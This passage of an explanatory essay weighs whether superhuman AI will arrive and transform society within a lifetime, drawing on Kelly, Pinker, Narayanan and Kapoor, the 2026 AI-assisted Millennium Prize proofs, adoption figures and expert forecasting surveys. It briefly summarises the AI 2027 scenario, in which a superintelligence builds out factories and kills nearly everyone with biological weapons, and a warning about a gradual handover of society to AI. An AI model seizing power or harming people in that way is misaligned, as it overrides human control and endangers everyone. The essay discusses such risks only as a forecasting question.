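Mother Jones found that many AI safety researchers place the extreme dangers a few years away. These researchers can accept that Anthropic has doubled its pace and still doubt Kokotajlo's date if they think AI will learn to choose research directions much more slowly than it learned to write code.

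## Would superhuman ability in some fields transform everything?

An AI that outdid the best people at AI research would still have to cure diseases, build factories and get permission from governments before human life changed beyond recognition. Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who proposed the Maes-Garreau law, accepts that machines as clever as people are possible, and probably cleverer ones too, but he doubts that they would change the world quickly. He has also argued that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, which makes it hard to say what such a machine would be.

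### Is there such a thing as smarter?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly rejects the idea of intelligence as a ladder with mice below us and machines about to climb past. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Calculators beat us at arithmetic and search engines beat us at recall, but we don't call either of them superhuman. Kelly expects AI to exceed us in many such abilities, but he doesn't expect any single system to exceed us in all of them. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

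He is right that any single scale would be arbitrary. If one system is better at proofs and another at negotiation, which is smarter depends on how much weight we give each skill. But we don't always need a scale to rank abilities. A system that is better than a person at every ability a job requires will do the job better, however we weight those abilities. Abilities the job doesn't require, such as remembering acorns, don't affect the comparison. The usual definition of superhuman AI requires only this kind of comparison for each sort of intellectual work.

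Trade-offs are a weaker obstacle than Kelly suggests, because they apply only when resources are fixed. An adult beats a toddler at nearly every mental task, although both have general-purpose brains. Kelly also asks whether human intelligence might already be close to the maximum. In chess and Go, at least, the maximum turned out to be well above human ability.

His best comparison is with physical machines. He is right that two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine can do everything an average person's body can, but the Industrial Revolution still transformed the world. Locomotives, looms and cranes each beat people at one job, and their owners combined them. A collection of specialised AI systems could have a similar effect even if none of them were superhuman in general. Their effect would depend on how much of the work still needed people.

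### Thinking and waiting

Kelly's other argument is about speed. In *Thinkism*, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". He contrasts this with a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding for artificial proteins a few hours later, and orders some proteins by email. Two days after that, a courier delivers the parts of a machine that can build advanced nanotechnology.

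Kelly calls the belief behind this scenario "thinkism", the idea that anyone intelligent enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. Someone has to do the experiments, which are slow because cells' metabolism is slow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than nature, but people have to check them with real-world tests that can't be rushed.

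The protein example has since come partly true. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins accurately, often in minutes, where laboratory work could take months or years. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. Kelly was right that such a system needed experimental data, but he underestimated how many new answers it could get from old experiments.

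His argument refutes the two-day scenario but is much weaker against a transformation that takes twenty years. He grants that a superhuman AI would speed up science and ask questions that no person would think of.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

Mathematics doesn't require experiments with cells or particle colliders, so thinking alone should get furthest there. In 2026, AI systems helped produce proofs for two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

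The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey pour slowly, tends to smooth out a flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can still reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup.

On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that blowup can happen. In the solution, a vortex tightens towards a point and stretches along its axis, spinning faster and faster while its total energy stays finite. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 100 AI agents first spent some 50 hours on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages and had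 a proof after 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Mathematicians disputed both the result and where it came from. The fluid in OpenAI's proof needs an outside force to make it blow up, and the force is designed for that purpose. The Clay Institute's wording permits this. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* notes that OpenAI claimed to have proved statements C and D, the two versions of the problem that allow a smooth force. But according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, an Israeli report, many mathematicians cared more about whether a fluid could blow up by itself.

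OpenAI had also started after hearing rumours that two other people had solved a Millennium problem. The two, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and New York University professor Tristan Buckmaster, had actually proved blowup for the Euler equations and several others, with a smooth outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called this a remarkable achievement and said the arguments contained significant AI input, which the two had spent weeks reworking. Buckmaster suspected OpenAI of using his information without permission. OpenAI denied this, along with all the allegations about the proof's origins that Howlett (2026) describes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

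On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, again made with heavy use of AI, that Navier–Stokes blowup can happen without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Experts had thought this route might work.

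### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that his zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread out about as regularly as they could be.

CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, setting the direction while Claude did much of the technical work. The proof relies on automorphic forms, highly symmetrical functions that Alpöge says he knows little about. It moves between them in a chain of steps called theta lifts, and Claude came up with the crucial idea of how long to make the chain. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved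 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version that people can read. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), a Chinese report, reproduces their joint statement, which says that they have "full confidence" in it. They had confirmed four things:

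1. The hypothesis is stated correctly in Lean.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found on their own computers.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
4. Several separate checking programs accept every step. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The first and third checks matter because a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Here David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already written the statement for Mathlib, in work described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to suit the proof. CzechCrunch mentions that people had recently found faults of this general kind in some of the Lean proofs OpenAI published.

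Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has repeated the checks on the Riemann proof and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Earlier reports that called the proof unverified, including one that Common Dreams published after the joint statement, are out of date. The Clay Institute has not awarded the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

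| Result | Who announced it | State of checking in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | OpenAI, September | Paper and Lean proof published; mathematicians trust it less than the Riemann proof |
| Euler blowup without a force | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, November | Readable paper, with a Lean version |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November | Lean version; paper still needs proper writing |
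| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, November | Lean and Mathlib communities certified it; nobody fully understands it yet |

The comparison in the first row comes from a BBC report relayed in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

A rival proof written without AI may show how far ahead of people the AI was. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which mathematicians are still checking. GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI* (2026) reports that the work took two people twelve years. If the draft is right, people could solve the problem without AI, but Alpöge and Claude needed about a hundredth of the time.

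Few people expected this so soon. Tao had recently speculated that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis together by 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

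### Why proofs may be a poor guide

These proofs don't imply that AI is about to be equally good at everything, because mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean checks proofs with a small piece of code called the kernel, which applies the rules of logic literally, without a language model's fuzziness. A model can therefore make any number of mistakes on the way to a proof, so long as the final version passes.

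A checker lets an unreliable system achieve more. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and 10,000 copies try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or 99.995%. The company can use a checker to find a correct answer, but without one it has to pay experts to find the roughly ten correct answers among the 10,000.

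Most important work has no such checker. No program can certify a peace treaty or a company strategy, and developers find it harder to train models for such work. Understanding AI suggests that future models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. In November, METR found that none of the models' designs for new AI tests were useful, which supports this view.

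However, a checker can only verify a proof that somebody has already found. There are far too many possible proofs of the Riemann hypothesis to try them at random, so Claude must have had some ability to pick promising ideas, even though Alpöge chose the overall approach. Tao said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Mathematicians will know better how inventive Claude was once they have fully understood the argument. If it contains a really new idea, the sharp distinction between checkable work and judgement will look less convincing.

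Much practical work is also easy to check. Engineers can test whether a program runs faster, whether a chip design meets its specification or whether a trained model scores higher. An AI that was superhuman only at such tasks would not write good laws, but it could matter a great deal to AI research, the field where automation would have the widest effects.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest case for slow change. They argue that AI will spread through the economy only as fast as people and organisations change, which takes decades. They still consider AI important, and they class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

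They separate four stages that people tend to treat as one: researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start to use the products, and firms and institutions reorganise themselves to benefit. Methods can improve very fast while firms and institutions hardly change. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because they had to rebuild factories arranged around one central steam engine to give each machine its own motor. In medicine, transport and other areas where mistakes kill people, regulators and managers slow adoption further, usually for good reasons.

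Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass trained people in many real tasks. They think that people with good tools are already near the limit in some of them, such as forecasting elections, because the outcome depends partly on chance. The 2026 proofs show that mathematics is not one of these tasks, but they don't weaken the argument about adoption. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical application. This major advance in ability therefore changed almost nobody's daily work.

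If superhuman AI arrived in 2040 and people took forty years to reorganise around it, as they did with electricity, a child born this year would be 54 by the end. The argument is therefore strong against sudden transformation, but weak against transformation within the lifetimes of people alive today.

### Intelligence and power

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and questions whether great intelligence would bring great power at all. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) answers Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In its worse ending, a superintelligence covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

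Pinker argues that people who find this plausible treat intelligence as a magic substance that can achieve anything in a large enough dose, a case he had already made in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to an end, and says it works only with knowledge about the world. Any real machine, he argues, has to learn about messy objects and people by dealing with them, one field at a time, even if a being that knew the position of every particle might be able to work out everything else. This is close to Kelly's point about experiments, but Pinker applies it to politics and war as well as science.

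He is right that nothing follows automatically from a high score on an intelligence scale. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and mathematicians who can follow a proof about theta lifts have no special influence over anyone. A machine's power would have limits, but they may not be low. Human abilities are limited too, yet we control what happens to every other large animal, mainly because we pool what we learn and use it to build tools. AI systems can do both, and thousands of copies can share what one of them discovers.

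A machine also needs much less cunning if people give it power. Companies already let AI agents write their software and use their computers, because it saves money. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, warned in November against a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams. People would transfer decisions to AI gradually, and no machine would have to outwit anybody. Pinker's argument is stronger against a sudden conquest than against a gradual handover.

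### What businesses and programmers did in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. If adoption continued in a straight line, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years and 90% in about eleven. Adoption more usually follows an S-curve, and one drawn through the same two figures would reach half of firms in about three years and 90% in about nine.

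That is faster than electricity but far from immediate. The survey probably overstates how much AI has changed firms, because a firm can answer yes whether it has rebuilt its whole business or has one employee who drafts emails with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the deeper changes to take much longer, and nothing in the survey suggests they are wrong.

Programming is a harder test for them, because programmers took up AI early and face few regulators. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's September account of the study, downloads did not rise to match.

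A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If coding had taken up 36% of the work on a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while the rest, such as deciding what to build and testing it, took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by at most 56%. Or much of the extra code may not have been worth having. In either case, a very large gain in one ability led to a modest gain in output and perhaps a smaller one in value to users.

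These figures describe how people use today's AI, and superhuman AI might be different. Firms may be slow to adopt AI because reorganising is hard, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or because current systems are too unreliable. If unreliability is the main reason, adoption could speed up sharply once AI improves. If AI could also test the software and judge what users want, the 64% of the work that stayed slow would shrink. The data can't separate these explanations, so they are better evidence about the next few years than about the 2040s.

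Adoption figures also leave out uses that need nobody's cooperation. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that three American government bodies issued a statement in early December about recent advances in cryptography, and that eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. GeekWeek mentions that Anthropic had just announced new research in the field. The details were still unclear. An attacker who can break an encryption method doesn't have to wait for firms to reorganise, but replacing that method on the world's computers requires the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Superhuman ability in a single branch of mathematics could therefore do damage quickly even if its benefits came slowly.

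### Could AI remove the delays?

People who expect rapid change accept that such delays have been long in the past, but they reply that the delays exist because people do the work, and that AI could take over this work too. Williams summarises their expectation as perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. He is sceptical, but he thinks the best objections, including those he shares, concern the speed and scale of change and do not show that the direction is wrong.

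An old firm may need twenty years to reorganise around AI, but a new one can be built around it from the start and take the old firm's customers. The recent rise in one-person firms might be an early sign of this. This route to adoption works well in software and advertising but badly in hospitals, railways and courts, which competitors can't simply replace and where the law decides who may do what.

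Experiments are harder to speed up, but researchers could run more of them at once and choose them better. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however well it is designed. But about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments. The first of them would still take as long as Kelly expects, but everything he says about cells is compatible with many results arriving after a long wait.

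The boldest part of the reply is that AI could design and run factories in which robots build more robots. The supply of physical labour would then grow as fast as the factories could copy themselves. Doubling every year would increase it about a thousandfold in a decade, while doubling every five years would increase it only fourfold. Nobody has built a factory of this kind, and the doubling time would depend on mines, power stations and planning permission as well as on intelligence. Robots are also starting from far behind, as METR's two-minute horizon for making coffee suggests.

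## How likely is it within a lifetime, if it is neither certain nor impossible?

If superhuman AI arrives by about 2060, a child born this year could live to see the result even if people take forty years to reorganise around it. The simplest way to quantify uncertainty about the arrival date is a hazard rate, the chance that superhuman AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before.

### Small yearly chances over a long time

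If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance of arrival within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Someone aged 25 in 2026 would be 85 after 60 years, and someone aged 40 would be 80 after 40 years.

| Chance each year | Within 15 years | Within 40 years | Within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 18% | 26% |
| 1% | 14% | 33% | 45% |
| 2% | 26% | 55% | 70% |
| 5% | 54% | 87% | 95% |

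If superhuman AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, it probably won't come in the next fifteen years, but today's 25-year-olds will probably live to see it. Many people who call themselves sceptics are sceptical only about the next decade or so. To give superhuman AI less than a 10% chance within sixty years, a sceptic would have to put the chance below about 1 in 570 every year.

The rate need not be constant. If it is 0.5% a year for fourteen years and 2% after that, the chance over sixty years is 63%, so a slow start makes little difference. The conclusion changes only if the rate falls. Someone who thinks the present boom in spending is the best chance for superhuman AI for a long time might put the rate at 3% a year for ten years and 0.2% a year for the next fifty. The total is then 33%, but 26 points of that fall in the first decade, so this view is not very sceptical about the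 near future.

### A rate from past effort alone

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson looks for a defensible rate by imagining someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year, this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has used, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

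He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone new to the universe who has seen the sun rise on each of *N* days. Laplace assumed that each sunrise has the same unknown probability and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. The chance of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). Applied to 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 65/66 chance of another year without it. The chance of sixteen such years in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%.

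Davidson rejects this answer, because the rule also gives AGI a 50% chance in the very first year. Anyone who had used it in 1956 would have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years. He keeps the method but lets the user choose the chance in the first year. In his preferred version, if that chance is 1/*X*, then

chance next year, after *n* years of failure = 1 / (*X* + *n*)

Laplace's rule sets *X* to 2. For larger values, *X* is also roughly the number of years within which someone in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of being developed. To find a sensible *X*, Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field was trying to build, and with inventions that transformed work and society. He favours values between 100 and 1,000.

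With *X* at 300, the yearly chance fell from 1 in 300 in 1956 to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. The failures were therefore weak evidence, and a very low estimate today has to come almost entirely from a very low starting estimate. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must think it would have been reasonable in 1956 to expect a wait of hundreds or thousands of years.

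Besides measuring effort by time, he counts each percentage rise in researchers' total work, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, as a new attempt. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as an attempt | Low first-year chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A rise in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
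| A rise in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The probabilities are higher in the lower rows because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, which would mean many attempts within a few years. The last column excludes failures before 2000, on the view that serious efforts began only then.

His overall estimate is a weighted average of such models, with a tenth of the initial weight on AGI being impossible. It gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other choices he finds plausible give 1–18% by 2036 and 5–35% by 2100. The central figures imply a chance of about 0.5% a year until 2036 and 0.2% a year afterwards. The rate falls because he assumes that the inputs can't keep growing so fast.

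One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an Epoch AI researcher's explanation of the method, calls the method useless because there was no clear first attempt at AGI and so no sensible probability for one. Davidson answers that the attempts are a convenience. The same formulas describe a spread of opinion about how much total effort AGI will need, which people can reasonably have opinions about. But someone still has to choose *X*, and Davidson says that this choice matters more than any other and that he made it by judgement.

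The method also leaves out everything people have learned about how AI works and how good it is, so the 8% is a starting point, as Davidson intended. If someone has decided since 2021 that the evidence is five times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't, Bayes's rule raises the 8% to 30%.

### Learning from a decade in which nothing happens

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year under "soon" and a 0.5% chance under "late". The probability of ten years passing without it is then 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, under "soon" and 0.995<sup>10</sup>, or about 95%, under "late". If ten years do pass without it, the probability of "soon" falls from 50% to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.95), or about 27%.

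| Years without arrival | Probability of "soon" | Chance of arrival in what remains of the sixty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 27% | 43% |
| 20 | 12% | 28% |
| 30 | 5% | 18% |

A person who reasons this way grows steadily less confident as decades pass without superhuman AI, and doesn't need to set a new deadline or declare the idea refuted. After three such decades, they would still see an 18% chance of it arriving in the next three, mostly because of the "late" hypothesis.

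Waiting teaches us slowly, though, and a lot of other evidence will appear in ten years. Any evidence 2.7 times as likely under "soon" as under "late" would cancel the effect of the whole decade's wait. If AI had become good at choosing research directions by 2036, most people would rightly give that more weight than the absence of superintelligence. If its judgement had hardly improved, the probability of "soon" should fall well below 27%. The two rates are invented, but people can apply the same steps to whatever rates they believe.

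### What AI Impacts asked researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and published the fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 replies. The respondents probably under-represent the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

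Surveyed researchers estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first round of the survey, in 2016. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Another question was about the full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The 50% date for this was 2098, 56 years after the date for machines that can do every task. The two dates ought to be close together, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the differences in definition and wording probably explain some of it. Someone who is forty now would be 56 on the earlier date and 112 on the later one.

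*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, lists such effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the tendency of optimists to enter the field. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations, which earlier summary charts left out, and showing how widely individual researchers disagree. Quoting 2042 alone omits the later of two answers from the same survey.

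AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told researchers to assume, when giving dates, that science would continue without major disruption, so a war or a worldwide ban could make the real chance lower than the survey suggests.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers it collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

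The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The panel's often-quoted median date of 2050 for AGI applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI comes this century. The chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same method gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and AGI becomes as likely as not around 2057. These figures imply a hazard rate of 1.7% to 2.7% a year for the whole century, so the panel's forecast looks much like the 2% row in the first table.

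Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. A made-up panel of three experts shows how far off the result can be.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | So, by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Second expert | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Third expert | 30% | 90% | 27% |
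| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

The medians multiply to 40%, but the median of the three actual forecasts is 27%. Other combinations would give an answer above 40%, and only the individual replies could show which is right. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts, which a single median does not show, accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

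The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI exists, because experts could argue for years over whether a system passed the 90% test in every occupation. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised the report after a blogger called titotal explained an error in how it had handled a question with similar wording.

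### Looser definitions and earlier dates

Surveys with easier definitions get earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. In the survey, 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by eight points, but the definition matters more. Those who said AGI already exists may think that today's models meet this definition, but hardly any of them would say that the models meet the Forecasting Research Institute's.

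The forecasting site Metaculus uses a fixed list of tests for its main question about general AI. A system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on set questions about academic subjects and programming. These tests make it easy to tell when the event has happened, but a machine could pass them all and still be a poor lawyer. Failing the model car test also wouldn't rule out superb legal work. A Metaculus date therefore can't confirm or refute the panel's.

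Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives his own estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching AGI. If the two estimates are independent, the chance that AI is doing half of all knowledge work by 2044 is at least 25%.

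Alexander expects AGI far sooner than the median expert does, but he still puts a quarter of his probability on dates after 2045. His reasons include a residual worry that "maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything" and the fact that some smart people, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, seem to think such late dates are possible. Up to 2045, his figures work out at about a 7% chance of AGI a year and the panel's at about 2%, but AGI by that date is neither certain nor impossible under either forecast.

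### From human-level to superhuman AI

Nearly all of these dates are for human-level AI. Chalmers put superhuman AI at most decades later, and researchers have mostly agreed. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than thirty years later.

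In the 2022 round of AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. Multiplying this by the panel's 40% chance of AGI by 2050 gives a 24% chance of superhuman AI by 2080. That figure is cautious because it counts only the cases in which human-level AI arrives by 2050. If superhuman AI followed almost at once, the chance by 2080 would be close to the panel's figure for AGI, about 70%. The estimate for someone now in their twenties therefore ranges from 24% to about 70%, depending mainly on how long superhuman AI takes to follow human-level AI. Both ends of the range combine answers from different people about different definitions, so the exact numbers are not reliable.

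The 2022 researchers were more confident that technological progress would speed up dramatically than that machines would become superhuman. They gave an 80% chance that technology would improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within those same thirty years. The median researcher gave an argument for the intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. Their confidence in the four claims therefore varied considerably, and they treated a transformed world as possible without machines that outperform everyone at everything.

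The panel was more reserved about the pace of change. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The experts' average probabilities were 35% for a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% for something comparable to agriculture, and 11% for something comparable to the rise of humans. The last is the closest to a singularity, and 11% is a high probability for such an event. The experts' estimates had risen a little in nine months, and the superforecasters' had risen about twice as much.

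### Answers older than the evidence

All of these surveys predate the evidence of November 2026. AI Impacts published its results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers in the Cybernews survey had seen OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September but not the later results.

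Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts quickly went out of date. Experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In the panel's first year, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly, that is about 6% a year, but it happened in roughly the first year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that, of the groups he compared, superforecasters and the general public had predicted the slowest progress over the past eighteen months.

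The panel's 40% by 2050 should probably go up, but the size of the increase depends on how much the evidence bears on the whole definition of AGI. If November's results were twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't, 40% would become 57%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely, it would become 44%. The proofs are consistent with a future in which AI masters whatever a computer can check but remains mediocre at everything else, which wouldn't meet the panel's definition. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is stronger evidence, because faster research could improve the other abilities too. The AI Futures Project moved its dates because of that estimate, and the panel's next answers will show whether less committed forecasters agree.

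### Aaronson's fog

Two sceptics, writing eighteen years apart, have defended versions of the intermediate position. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) after reading Kurzweil. He accepted that the "Rapture of the Nerds" is compatible with all known laws of physics and might even happen if humanity survives long enough, but he was not convinced that it would happen before 2045 or even 2300. If forced to guess, he would have said that reaching human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", possibly with surprises along the way.

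His main reason came from his own field, where people can often state a problem perfectly clearly and have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer first. In 2008, researchers still had many such questions to answer before they could reach human-level AI. Mathematicians did eventually solve some very hard problems, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the best of them could not tell beforehand how far away a solution was. He had also worked on AI as a student, and saw a field making exciting progress with a very long way to go. He found no support in the history of science for the critics' assumption that AI had to be failing, or for the enthusiasts' assumption that it would reach its goal within their lifetimes.

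Yudkowsky replied in a comment under *The Singularity Is Far* that fog hides near things as well as distant ones. People who don't know how to build something will feel that it is very hard, and will mistake their ignorance for knowledge that it is far off. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away or impossible when it was a century off, and also when it was five years off. His is the better argument, because the uncertainty Aaronson describes as fog supports a wide range of dates, and "centuries or millennia" covers only the far end of that range.

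Even Aaronson's guess leaves some chance within a lifetime. If human-level AI had a constant yearly chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving within 500 years, it would have an 8% chance of arriving in the first sixty. Aaronson's mention of surprises suggests that he would not have ruled this out. He made the guess in 2008, and in 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI, so the essay is not good evidence of his present view.

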